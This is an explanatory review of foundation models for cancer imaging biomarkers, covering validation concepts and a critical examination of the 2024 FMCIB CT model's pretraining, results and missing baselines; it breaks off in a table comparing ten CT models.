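# Foundation models for cancer imaging biomarkers: what they promise and how well they have been validated

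## Imaging biomarkers, pretrained models and the steps of validation

A foundation model for cancer imaging is a neural network that researchers train once on a large, varied set of medical images and then reuse for many prediction tasks. The images are usually CT scans or digitised slides of tumour tissue. Researchers may use the network to tell malignant lumps from benign ones, estimate survival, or predict which mutation a tumour carries or which patients a drug will help. Each prediction is a candidate imaging biomarker. Oncologists were testing imaging biomarkers long before these networks existed, and the same tests apply to the networks.

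### Kinds of biomarker

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) define a biomarker as a characteristic measured as an indicator of normal biology, disease or response to treatment. An imaging biomarker comes from one or more medical images. *Imaging biomarker roadmap for cancer studies* (O'Connor, Aboagye and colleagues, 2016), a consensus statement for two European cancer research organisations, includes both numbers, such as a tumour volume in millilitres, and categories, such as a cancer stage that a doctor reads from a scan. It estimates that the field produced roughly 10,000 studies between 2004 and 2014, and notes that few biomarkers of any kind guide clinical decisions.

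The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Diagnostic Biomarker* (2016) defines a diagnostic biomarker as one that detects or confirms a disease, or identifies its subtype. The BI-RADS categories that radiologists assign to mammogram findings are diagnostic biomarkers for breast cancer.

A prognostic biomarker indicates the likely course of a disease in someone who already has it. The standard example is TNM stage, which records the extent of the tumour and any spread to lymph nodes or distant organs.

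A predictive biomarker identifies people who are more likely than similar people to benefit from a particular treatment or be harmed by it. For example, doctors inject patients who have neuroendocrine tumours with a weakly radioactive tracer and see where it collects. If the tumour takes up more of the tracer than the liver or bone marrow does, they can prescribe a related drug that carries a stronger radioactive dose to the same place.

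People often mistake prognostic markers for predictive ones. If patients with a high score live longer on a new drug, the score may be predictive, because the drug works better for them, or only prognostic, because their disease is milder and they would have lived longer on the old drug too. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (2016) states that studies of patients who all had the same therapy generally cannot separate the two explanations, and that doing so usually requires a comparison group on another treatment.

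### Scans and slides as data

A CT scanner rotates an X-ray source and a detector around the patient, and a computer reconstructs the measurements as a stack of slices. Each slice is made of small blocks called voxels, which are about 0.2 to 1.5 millimetres across on clinical machines, according to a review of bone imaging, *Understanding the structural biology of osteomalacia*. Each voxel holds one number for how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays, measured in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1000. With one-millimetre voxels, a round lung nodule two centimetres across is recorded as about 4,200 numbers.

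Images of tissue slides are far larger. A laboratory cuts a thin section of the tumour, stains it and scans it under a microscope. At 40-fold magnification, the image can reach 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, as *PathEX* notes. That is too many for a network to process at once, so software cuts the image into tiles, commonly 256 pixels square and sometimes numbering tens of thousands. The label, such as a mutation or a survival time, usually applies to the whole slide or the patient, and nobody has marked which tiles are relevant to it.

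### Radiomics

Radiomics was the usual way to turn a tumour into numbers before pretrained networks arrived, and it remains the method that they have to beat. Shur, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Radiomics in Oncology*, describe the procedure. A radiologist or a program first draws the outline of the tumour. Software then computes a list of features that people chose in advance:

- shape features, such as volume, diameter and elongation;
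- intensity features, such as the mean brightness and its spread, which ignore where each voxel lies;
- texture features, which compare voxels with their neighbours.

Texture needs its own measurements because patches with different textures can have the same mean and spread of brightness. Suppose half the pixels in a square patch are bright and half are dark. The mean and spread are the same whether the pixels alternate like the squares of a chessboard or form two plain halves. Counting how often adjacent pixels share a brightness distinguishes the two patterns, since they never do in the chessboard and nearly always do in the halves.

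Next, two readers outline the same tumours, and the researchers discard as unstable any feature whose values differ too much between the readers. The remaining features become the inputs to a statistical model, such as logistic regression for a yes-or-no question or Cox regression for survival time. People can often interpret a radiomic model because each input has a definition. But the feature values also depend on factors unrelated to the tumour. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* (Missaoui, Saadaoui and colleagues, 2026) lists slice thickness, X-ray tube voltage and the software filter used in reconstruction among the settings that shift feature values, and says that shape features change less than intensity or texture features.

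Radiomics also needs labelled patients. Shur and colleagues' guide gives a rule of thumb of 10 to 15 patients per feature in the final model. A model with ten features therefore needs at least 100 patients for training and 33 more for testing. If half the records turn out to be unusable, the team must start with 266 patients.

### Why pretrain

Finding 266 patients with a known outcome is hard because a survival label requires following the patient, typically for three to five years in the studies that O'Connor and colleagues have in mind. For rare cancers, there may never be enough such patients. Meanwhile, hospital archives hold enormous numbers of images with no recorded outcome.

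Self-supervised learning can use those images because it creates a training task from the images themselves. In one common version, the software makes two altered copies of a scan, for example by cropping them differently or changing the brightness. The network learns to give the two copies similar outputs and to give other scans different ones. To do this, it has to detect what stays constant in the tissue, and the training doesn't require patient outcomes. *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk*, which builds its predictor on the pathology model Prov-GigaPath, reports that this first stage of the model's training used 1.3 billion tiles from 171,189 slides. The Foundation Model for Cancer Imaging Biomarkers (FMCIB), which a Harvard-led group published in 2024, applied the approach to tumours on CT.

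The hope is that the second stage, the clinical task, then needs far fewer labels. *The age of foundation models*, a comment in *Nature Reviews Clinical Oncology*, makes this argument and adds that the need for labels had tied AI development to large centres and common cancers. The argument is plausible, but pretraining doesn't provide more patients for testing. A model that learned from 50 labelled patients must still be tested on enough labelled patients to show that it works.

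### Linear probes and fine-tuning

A pretrained network outputs a list of numbers for each image, called the image's embedding. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but an example with two is enough to show how people use them.

Suppose a hospital has 200 lung nodules with biopsy results. The network represents nodule A as the numbers (0.9, 0.2) and nodule B as (0.1, 0.7). In a linear probe, researchers leave the network unchanged and fit only one weight per number, plus a constant. If the fit gives weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of zero, nodule A scores 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6 and nodule B scores 2 × 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.5. The logistic function, which maps any score to a value between 0 and 1, converts these to cancer probabilities of 83% and 38%.

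Fine-tuning starts from the same network but also uses the 200 biopsy results to adjust its internal weights, which may number many millions. This changes the embeddings. If nodule B is benign, training might move its embedding from (0.1, 0.7) to (0, 1.4). With the same final weights, its predicted probability of cancer would then fall to 20%.

A linear probe is quick to train, and because it has few parameters, its performance gives a fair idea of what information the embedding already contained. Fine-tuning can draw on information that was hard to extract from the pretrained embedding, but it can also fit chance patterns in the 200 nodules, such as which scanner was used for the sicker patients. Comparing one model under a probe with another after fine-tuning therefore confounds the difference between the models with the difference between the training methods. Slides also need a second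 model to combine thousands of tile embeddings into a single prediction.

### Measures of performance

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients with cancer above those without it. For example, a model might score two patients with cancer at 0.9 and 0.4, and three without cancer at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The patient with cancer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one patient with cancer and one without, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

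The C-index applies the same idea to survival. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk died first. A pair isn't comparable if incomplete follow-up makes it impossible to tell who died first, for example when one patient left the study alive at month 10 and the other died at month 14. Scores for prognosis tend to be low. *From Task-Specific Tools to Generalist Models* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports on a *Cell Reports Medicine* review in which prognostic AUCs in radiology ranged from 0.52 to 0.70 and the evidence for diagnostic tasks was more mature.

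Any such figure comes from a limited number of patients, and its confidence interval indicates how far chance alone could have moved it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, its AUC was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.93. The interval was calculated by redrawing the sample at random 1,000 times and recalculating the AUC each time. It accounts for chance in which women entered the study, but not for how the AUC might change at a hospital with different equipment or patients.

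Calibration measures how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk, about 20% should turn out to have the disease. ADNEX ranked the women well but underestimated their risk overall. There were 23% more cancers than the sum of its probabilities. AUC cannot detect this error because it depends only on ranking. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but even the women at highest risk would appear safe enough to skip major surgery.

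### Why a good AUC does not settle clinical use

Doctors need a cut-off to act on a score. At a given cut-off, sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a model with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity has an AUC of about 0.93, which would be a strong result in most papers. We can apply this model to two groups of 1,000 people, one where 5% have cancer and one where 49% do, as in the ADNEX study.

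| Per 1,000 people | 5% have cancer | 49% have cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers flagged | 45 | 441 |
| Cancers missed | 5 | 49 |
| False alarms | 190 | 102 |
| Share of positive results that are true | 19% | 81% |

The model and its AUC are the same in both columns. At 5% prevalence, four out of five positive results are wrong because so many of the people tested are healthy.

Whether 19% is good enough depends on whether a positive result leads to, say, a second scan or the removal of part of a lung, so no AUC is high enough to make a model useful by itself. Van Calster and colleagues recommend measuring net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives divided by how many unnecessary procedures it is worth accepting to catch one cancer. If the agreed number is nine, the model in the left-hand column has a net benefit of 45 − 190/9, or about 24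 net true positives per 1,000 people, which is better than treating nobody or everybody. If it is three, the net benefit is 45 − 190/3, or about −18, and the clinic would do better to ignore the model at this cut-off.

### The steps of validation

The 2016 roadmap distinguishes several things that people often call "validation". Technical validation tests whether any centre can make the measurement and get comparable values. Biological validation links the marker to a feature of the tumour, such as its blood flow. Clinical validation shows that the marker is related to a clinical variable such as survival. Clinical utility means that using the marker improves health or gives information that helps care. O'Connor and colleagues say bluntly that clinical validation is easier to establish than clinical utility and less meaningful. Permission to sell a device is separate and has its own rules.

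For blood and tissue tests, technical validation mostly comes before other kinds of validation. For imaging, they happen at the same time, because studies across many hospitals and scanner makes are expensive and tend to come late. Prediction models are still tested in a rough order.

**Repeatability** means that the output barely changes when a patient is scanned, gets up, lies down again and is rescanned on the same machine. Reproducibility is a harder test, with different machines, operators or sites. Researchers often don't test repeatability. Of 86 early trials that used a contrast-enhanced MRI biomarker to study drugs against tumour blood vessels, only 12 measured it. A marker that fails the test is too noisy to follow change in a patient. Passing proves little, because a program that returned 0.5 for everyone would pass perfectly.

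**Held-out patients from the same source.** Researchers set some patients aside, train the model on the rest and test it once on those set aside. Good results mean that the model has done more than memorise its training cases, provided that no patient has images in both sets. Such overlap is data leakage and inflates the score. Even without leakage, both sets reflect the practices of the hospital that supplied the data, and the model may rely on them. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78 on a random held-out set. The AUC fell to 0.67 when evaluators matched fracture and non-fracture patients for age, sex, weight and symptoms, and to 0.52 when they also matched for hospital variables such as the scanner model and the priority of the X-ray order. Much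 of the network's apparent performance therefore came from patient characteristics and hospital processes.

**External validation** tests the finished model on patients from institutions that supplied none of its training data. Some researchers also count later patients from the original hospital, which is a weaker test. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a 2022 systematic review, compared internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance was 6% lower on external data on average, but the change ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular model will perform. Only 18.8% of the studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* included an external test.

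Testing a model at one outside hospital does not establish how well it will perform at others. In a study of ovarian tumour models across 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model ranked patients more accurately at the specialist centres. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that researchers should not call a model "externally valid" but should report how it performed at particular places and times. They cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, which would be hard to meet in many external tests in oncology.

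External validation normally uses archived images that somebody has selected and cleaned. In a **silent trial**, the model runs on new patients as they arrive, and their clinicians do not see its output. The clearest example is from outside cancer. *The silent trial* tested a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants, and its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live data. The children's ages, the balance of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed, and no retrospective test had caught the problem. After corrections, the model reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

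A silent trial cannot show what doctors would do with the output, because they never see it. For a survival model it is also slow, because patients' outcomes take years to observe. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the one of interest, which saves time but relies on that correlation holding. There is also no settled way to run silent trials. A review announced in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found large variation in how they are conducted and what they measure.

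In **a trial that measures benefit to patients**, some patients receive care with the model and others without it, ideally assigned at random, and investigators compare how they fare. Only this step tests clinical utility directly. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, counted 86 randomised trials across medicine, 81% of which had a positive result on the main measure. The value of a positive result depends on what was measured, because a model can help find more lesions without helping anyone live longer or avoid an operation.

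Even a trial with the right measure tests only one version of the model, at one cut-off, in the hospitals that took part, and its results can become outdated as medical care changes. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, had a steady AUC of 0.79 to 0.85 in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Over those years, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Using a model can also make its predictions less accurate, because if doctors act on its warnings and prevent deaths, the patients it marked as high-risk will survive more often than it predicted.

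## The 2024 Harvard model trained on 11,467 CT lesions

FMCIB has gone through the early steps of that sequence: a repeat-scan test, tests on held-out cases and, for one task, external validation on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. Its developers work in the Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (AIM) programme at Mass General Brigham, a Harvard-affiliated hospital system, with partners in Maastricht and Aarhus. In *Foundation model for cancer imaging biomarkers*, Pai, Bontempi and colleagues (2024) claim that one pretrained network gives better predictors than existing networks, especially when labelled patients are scarce.

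### From a radiologist's mark to a 50 mm cube

The pretraining images come from DeepLesion, a public dataset of 32,735 lesions from 4,427 patients, drawn from two decades of CT scans at the NIH Clinical Center. Radiologists had measured these lesions in routine work under RECIST, the standard rules for tracking tumour size. *Learning from Multiple Datasets with Heterogeneous and Partial Labels for Universal Lesion* (2020) explains that radiologists measure a lesion on the slice where it looks largest, so each mark is a pair of diameters on one slice rather than an outline. "Lesion" here means any abnormal spot, including cysts and enlarged lymph nodes, and *Depth-Aware Networks for Multi-Organ Lesion Detection in Chest CT Scans* notes that DeepLesion does not record which ones are malignant.

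Pai and colleagues excluded scans with slices thicker than 3 mm, which left 16,518 lesions. They set aside 5,051 lesions with a recorded anatomical location for the first test and pretrained the model on the other 11,467, which came from 5,513 scans of 2,312 patients.

Software then resampled each scan to one-millimetre voxels and cut out a cube of 50 × 50 × 50 voxels around the midpoint of the radiologist's measurement. It rescaled the Hounsfield values to run from 0 to 1 by adding 1,024 and dividing by 3,072, so water becomes 0.33. An earlier preprint of the study, *Foundation Models for Quantitative Biomarker Discovery in Cancer Imaging* by Pai, Bontempi and colleagues (2023), explains that this size was chosen because 50 mm covers 93% of the DeepLesion diameters along one axis and 97% along the other. A tumour wider than 5 cm does not fit in the cube, so the network receives only the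 middle of it.

The published paper calls the 11,467 lesions "unlabelled", which is true in that pretraining used no diagnosis, body site or outcome. But a radiologist had found and measured every lesion, and the position of that measurement determined what the network saw. The group's online guide, AIM Harvard's *Reproducing Foundation Model Training*, more exactly calls the procedure "self-supervised/weakly supervised". A purely self-supervised method could use any archive of scans, whereas this one needs someone to have marked each lesion. At the NIH the marks already existed. A hospital that wanted to add its own scans to the pretraining set would have to find such marks, make them or use detection software. Anyone who uses the finished model must also supply the centre of the tumour, although that takes much less work than drawing the full outline that radiomics requires.

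### The pretraining task

The method is a modified form of SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, developed for ordinary photographs. The network is trained to match altered copies of the same picture, and the choice of alterations matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues found that colour alone is enough to match copies that differ only in cropping. They suspected that networks use this shortcut without learning much about the content, so they also distort the colours. CT has no colour, so Pai and colleagues instead shift the distribution of brightness values at random, and also apply changes such as rotating and flipping the cube.

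The network is a 3D ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network adapted to volumes. It turns each cube into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. During pretraining, a small network called a projection head condenses the embedding into a shorter list, which is used to compute the training score. The list has 128 numbers by default in AIM Harvard's published code, *exneg_simclr*. SimCLR discards the head after pretraining and keeps the embedding. Chen and colleagues found that training with a head made the embedding better for later tasks.

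The training score, or loss, has the name NT-Xent (normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy). For one altered copy *i* and its partner *j*, it is

ℓᵢⱼ = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

- zᵢ and zⱼ are the short lists of numbers for the two copies of the same lesion, the "positive pair".
- zₖ stands in turn for every candidate that the network must choose among: the true partner zⱼ and all the "negatives". Σₖ adds up the terms for all of them.
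- sim is the cosine similarity of two lists. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
- τ is the temperature, a fixed number that sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Pai and colleagues tried several values and kept 0.1.
- exp makes every term positive, so the fraction is the true partner's share of the total. The negative logarithm turns a share of 1 into a loss of 0 and a small share into a large loss.

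Suppose the two copies of a lesion have a similarity of 0.8, and there are two negatives with similarities of 0.5 and 0.1. Dividing each similarity by the temperature, 0.1, and applying exp gives about 2,981, 148 and 3. The matching copy's share of the total is 95%, and the loss is 0.05. If the first negative also had a similarity of 0.8, the share would drop to 50% and the loss would rise to 0.69. With the original similarities, the first negative accounts for 98% of the negatives' total. At a temperature of 1 it would account for only 60%, so training would put more weight on negatives that the network already distinguishes from the lesion.

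FMCIB differs from SimCLR in its choice of negatives. SimCLR uses the other images in the batch, which here would be other lesions. Pai and colleagues instead use random patches from the rest of the scan that do not overlap the lesion's own cube. These background patches are the only negatives in the group's code for the loss, AIM Harvard's *ntxent_mined_loss*. The network is therefore trained to tell lesions from everything else in the body rather than from one another.

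The modified loss does not push different lesions apart. A network could in principle reach the lowest possible loss by giving all lesions one output and all background the opposite output, which would not help separate benign nodules from malignant ones. Evidently that did not happen. The team compared pretraining methods by fitting linear probes to predict where in the body a lesion lies. The modified version reached a balanced accuracy of 0.779 (95% interval 0.750 to 0.810), against 0.696 (0.663 to 0.728) for ordinary SimCLR. An auto-encoder, which learns by compressing an image and rebuilding it, did worst. Perhaps the 4,096 numbers beneath the projection head retain plenty of detail about the tissue because recognising a lesion requires it.

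Some of the random "background" patches used as negatives very probably contain lesions. *Lesion Harvester* (2020) estimates that DeepLesion contains about as many unmarked lesions as marked ones, because radiologists in routine practice do not measure everything they see. When a negative patch contains a lesion, the loss trains the network to treat that lesion as background. The results suggest that pretraining worked despite these errors, but they are another drawback of relying on marks that doctors made for a different purpose.

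### Three prediction tasks

Pai and colleagues tested the pretrained network with a linear probe and with fine-tuning. The table gives the better of the two results for each test.

| Task | Labelled cases for training and tuning | Test cases | Better version | Result (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Body site of lesion | 3,830 lesions, DeepLesion | 1,221 lesions, DeepLesion | Fine-tuned | Balanced accuracy 0.804 (0.775–0.835) |
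| Malignancy of lung nodule | 507 nodules, LUNA16 | 170 nodules, LUNA16 | Fine-tuned | AUC 0.944 (0.907–0.972) |
| Two-year survival in lung cancer | 291 patients, HarvardRT | 420 patients, LUNG1 | Linear probe | AUC 0.638 (0.584–0.692) |
| Two-year survival in lung cancer | the same 291 patients | 133 patients, RADIO | Linear probe | AUC 0.653 (0.532–0.771) |

The body-site task has eight categories, such as lung, liver and bone. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each category, so guessing would score 0.125. The result confirms that the embeddings hold information about tissue, but it isn't a biomarker, since anyone looking at the full scan can already see whether a lesion is in the liver. The test lesions come from the same hospital archive as the pretraining lesions. The team also chose its pretraining method by comparing scores on these same 1,221 lesions, which slightly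 inflates the final figure, though a lucky choice wouldn't explain a lead of 0.08 over ordinary SimCLR.

Predicting nodule malignancy is closer to a clinical question. LUNA16 is a public collection of 888 chest CT scans from seven academic centres. Pai and colleagues selected the 677 nodules with at least one indication of suspected malignancy and split them at random into 338 for training, 169 for tuning and 170 for testing. The images were not used in pretraining, but the team trained and tested the final predictor on nodules from the same collection, so this is a held-out test, not external validation. The labels are radiologists' judgements from the scans, not biopsy results. The AUC of 0.944 therefore measures agreement with expert readers, which is a less demanding standard than detecting cancer.

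The survival task is the hardest of the three and has the best test design. The team trained on patients who had radiotherapy in Boston, then tested on radiotherapy patients in Maastricht (LUNG1) and on patients referred for surgery at Stanford and a nearby veterans' hospital (RADIO). The Boston scans came from a GE machine and the Maastricht scans from a Siemens one. Some signal still carried over. When the team divided patients into high-risk and low-risk groups at a threshold fixed on Boston patients, survival differed between the groups in both test sets.

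But the signal is weak. The AUC of 0.638 in LUNG1 is much closer to guessing than to perfect ranking, and the interval in RADIO goes as low as 0.532. RADIO has 133 patients, so its smaller outcome group cannot exceed 66, well below the 100 to 200 in the rule of thumb that Van Calster and colleagues cite. In the preprint, Pai and colleagues reported a RADIO AUC of 0.61 on 144 patients, with an interval of 0.501 to 0.720. The published analysis has 11 fewer patients and an AUC 0.04 higher. A change of that size is to be expected in a group this small, and neither figure deserves much weight on its own.

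Which version performs better also depends on the task. The fine-tuned model did better than the linear probe on body site and malignancy, but in the preprint it scored 0.532 on RADIO, while the linear probe scored 0.61. "The foundation model" in the paper's summary therefore refers to two predictors, and anyone starting a new task has to choose between them before seeing the test results.

### Training with 51 nodules

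The claim of label efficiency rests on experiments in which the team repeated the first two tasks with half, a fifth and a tenth of the labelled cases, while keeping the full test set. For malignancy, that meant 254, 101 and 51 nodules. The preprint's extended data compare both versions of FMCIB with the same kind of network trained from random starting weights:

| Labelled nodules | Linear probe: gain in AUC (95% interval) | Fine-tuned: gain in AUC (95% interval) |
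| --- | --- | --- |
| 254 | 0.133 (0.064 to 0.207) | 0.136 (0.070 to 0.199) |
| 101 | 0.285 (0.193 to 0.370) | 0.200 (0.092 to 0.308) |
| 51 | 0.312 (0.211 to 0.408) | 0.008 (−0.089 to 0.101) |

The probe's lead grows mainly because its rival gets worse. Its own performance stayed fairly steady. Fine-tuning, on the other hand, lost all of its advantage by 51 nodules and did no better than starting from nothing. Pai and colleagues suggest overfitting, because a few dozen nodules cannot constrain the network's roughly 200 million weights. Body site showed the same pattern. The probe stayed ahead of every rival at all three reduced sizes, whereas the fine-tuned version lost its significant lead once the labels were down to 20%. (The paper gives 505 lesions as the 10% sample for this task, although a tenth of the 3,830 training and tuning lesions would be 383.)

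The probe's success is surprising because it has 4,096 inputs, and the radiomics rule of 10 to 15 patients per feature would require more than 40,000 patients. That rule assumes that each feature's weight is fitted freely. Software can instead penalise large weights, so that the classifier relies on broad patterns shared by many inputs. A good embedding makes such patterns easy to find.

The evidence for label efficiency is good for one way of using the model, on two tasks. However, the intervals come from resampling the 170 test nodules, so they don't account for how results would vary with a different training sample of 51 nodules. The team also didn't run the experiment on survival, because those datasets are already small and it considered cutting them further uninformative. That is reasonable, but survival labels are the slowest to collect, so label efficiency remains untested on the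 task where it would be most useful.

### Repeat scans, shifted centres and gene activity

The team tested repeatability on RIDER, a public dataset of lung cancer patients who had two chest CT scans within 15 minutes. Among 26 patients, the linear probe's survival predictions had an intraclass correlation of 0.984, so roughly 98% of the variation in scores came from differences between patients rather than between two scans of the same patient.

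That is a good result, but the comparison network scored 0.966 in the same test. In the preprint, that network predicted survival in LUNG1 with an AUC of only 0.566, so predictions can be stable and still nearly uninformative. The two RIDER scans also used the same imaging protocol, so the test measures repeatability but doesn't show how the output would change with another scanner or reconstruction filter.

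The second stability test measured how much the results depend on the choice of centre point, since two radiologists who click on the same tumour will not hit the same voxel. Pai and colleagues moved the centre of each LUNG1 tumour at random 50 times, typically by about 4 mm along each axis, and recomputed the predictions. Both the embeddings and the survival AUC varied significantly less for the linear probe than for the comparison network, and the preprint gives a standard deviation of 0.004 for the probe. This supports a practical advantage over radiomics, where feature values depend on how each reader draws the outline. However, random shifts of a few millimetres do not capture other disagreements between real readers, such as which of two lesions is the primary tumour, or where a tumour ends and collapsed lung begins.

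To test whether the survival score is related to tumour biology, the team used gene-expression measurements from 130 patients in RADIO. From the genes with above-average expression, they took the 500 whose expression varied most and correlated each with the model's predictions. The correlations were stronger for FMCIB than for the comparison network (P = 0.008). Genes with a correlation above 0.1 tended to belong to immune pathways, including interferon signalling and PD-1 signalling, the pathway that several major immunotherapy drugs block.

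A threshold of 0.1 is very low, corresponding to 1% of the variation in a gene's activity. With 130 patients, about a quarter of genes with no connection to the score would pass it by chance. Immune genes also tend to rise and fall together, so if one passes by chance, many others will too, and the result can look like a coherent pathway. Even a real correlation could be indirect. For example, a score that mostly followed tumour size would correlate with any gene whose activity differs between large and small tumours. Pai and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and say that it needs more rigorous work.

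### The missing baselines

According to the paper's abstract, models built on FMCIB "significantly outperformed" both conventional supervised networks and other pretrained ones. There were four rivals:

- a 3D ResNet50 trained from random weights on each task;
- the same network trained first on body site and then fine-tuned on the other tasks;
- Med3D, a public network pretrained on 3D medical scans;
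- Models Genesis, another public pretrained network, which the team left out of the malignancy comparison because its pretraining had used the same LUNA16 scans.

FMCIB clearly beat the two networks without outside pretraining, but fine-tuned Med3D came closer. On the body-site task, FMCIB's lead over Med3D was not significant in balanced accuracy (P = 0.059) but was significant on a second measure. Its leads on malignancy (0.944 against 0.917, P = 0.134) and LUNG1 (P = 0.053) were not significant. On RADIO, the only significant difference was between the linear probe and the network trained from random weights. FMCIB's linear probe was also ahead of Med3D in the tests with fewer labels. The evidence favours FMCIB over Med3D when labels are few. With the full training sets, its lead is consistent in direction but too small to confirm with these test sets.

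All four comparison models are neural networks. Neither the methods section of the published paper nor the preprint's extended data includes a radiomics model, a model using clinical facts such as age and cancer stage, or a prediction from tumour volume alone. The authors passed over radiomics because it requires precise outlines and its features vary with the reader and the scanner. Those are good reasons to want a replacement, but they don't show that the foundation model predicts better than radiomics.

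The lack of a comparison with tumour volume is a serious gap in the survival results. Patients with larger tumours generally do worse, and a network given a 50 mm cube centred on the tumour can easily learn how much of the cube the tumour fills. A model based on size alone might also reach an AUC above 0.6. The comparison would have taken little work, because the team already used experts' full 3D outlines to locate the tumour centres in HarvardRT, LUNG1 and RADIO, and tumour volume can be calculated directly from those outlines.

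In *End-to-end reproducible AI pipelines in radiology using the cloud*, Bontempi, Nuernberg and colleagues (2024), from the same research group, reran a supervised survival network that the group had published in 2018. It had an AUC of 0.61 on 421 LUNG1 patients, well within FMCIB's interval of 0.584 to 0.692. FMCIB, published six years after the older network and trained with a new method, therefore improved on it by perhaps 0.03 on this dataset. However, FMCIB's survival predictor used only 203 patients for training and 88 for tuning, all from one centre, whereas the older network used labelled patients from several institutions. The older network's AUC also depended heavily on which patients were tested. It was 0.70 on the 206 LUNG1 patients in the original study, before the group added those it had first excluded for missing data.

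Pai and colleagues note that their study was retrospective, so it cannot show whether the model would be practical in a clinic. They call for tests across demographic groups and on hospital patients whose data differ from the pretraining data. They expect that adding clinical data would improve predictions, and they leave open whether more pretraining data would help. Their maps of the regions that influenced each prediction mostly highlighted the tumour and the tissue around it, but they warn that such maps have known technical weaknesses and that the model remains hard to interpret.

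### Replication and publicity

FMCIB is unusually easy to check because the group released the network's weights, code, embeddings and predictions, according to the project's page (Pai, 2024, *Foundation Models for Cancer Imaging Biomarkers*). The exception is HarvardRT, which contains private patient data. Outsiders can therefore rerun the survival tests, but they need the hospital's permission to retrain the survival predictor from the original scans.

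Bontempi and colleagues rebuilt the survival analysis on the Imaging Data Commons, a US National Cancer Institute service that hosts public scans in the cloud. They downloaded the LUNG1 and RADIO images, ran the released model and obtained AUCs of 0.64 and 0.65, matching the original paper. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 1.43 for the high-risk group relative to the low-risk group in LUNG1 (interval 1.16 to 1.76) and 2.4 in RADIO (1.29 to 4.46).

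Replicating the results with a new pipeline rules out many errors in data handling and shows that the published figures do not depend on one laboratory's computers. But Bontempi and colleagues belong to the group that built FMCIB, and they say they chose the model partly because they knew it well. They also used the same 420 and 133 patients, so the replication adds no evidence about how the model would perform at another hospital.

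The hospital's press release claimed more than the paper did. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Use Foundation Models to Discover New Cancer Imaging Biomarkers*, which Medical Xpress (2024) carried in May, announces a discovery in its headline. The paper's abstract refers to the "potential of foundation models in discovering new imaging biomarkers", and its experiments used three prediction tasks that researchers had worked on before. The release describes the training set as 11,467 images of abnormal scans, but it was 11,467 lesions from about half as many scans. The release also says the methods remained stable across "differences in acquisition", but the dedicated stability tests used the RIDER scans, taken 15 minutes apart under one protocol, and simulated shifts of the centre point. The survival task came closest to testing different scanners, and the AUC there was about 0.64.

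The release reports "strong associations" with immune-related pathways, and the paper's abstract also calls them strong. The paper's discussion of limitations adds the word "preliminary", which the press office left out of the release.

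## Ten CT models tested on the same six tumour datasets

FMCIB's developers had compared it with only two other pretrained networks, Med3D and Models Genesis, but many more were available by 2025. In *Foundation model embeddings for quantitative tumor imaging biomarkers*, Aerts, Pai and colleagues (2025) tested ten models using the same procedure on six public datasets containing 3,244 scans of lung, kidney and liver tumours. They named the collection TumorImagingBench and released its code and data.

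The group that ran the comparison also built two of the ten models, FMCIB and CT-FM, so it has an interest in the outcome. CT-FM is newer than FMCIB and was pretrained on far more data, but it came last on one dataset, and the group published that result.

### One procedure for ten models

The models differ widely in their pretraining.

| Model | Pretraining images | Pretraining task |
| --- | --- | --- |
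| Models Genesis | 623 chest CT scans | Restoring corrupted images |
| SuPreM | 9,262 abdominal CT scans | Outlining organs, from labelled examples |
| VISTA3D | 11,454 CT scans | Outlining organs and lesions, from labelled examples |
| FMCIB | 11,467 CT lesions | Telling lesions from background |
| Merlin | 15,331 abdominal CT scans | Matching scans to radiology reports and diagnosis codes |
| CT-CLIP | 25,692 chest CT scans | Matching scans to radiology reports |
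| PASTA | 30,000 synthetic CT scans | Outlining artificial tumours and matching them to text |
| CT-FM | 148,000 CT scans | Matching altered copies of the same piece of a scan |
| Voco | 160,000 CT scans | Working out where in the body a piece of a scan belongs |
| MedImageInsight | 3.7 million medical images of several types | Matching images to text and labels |

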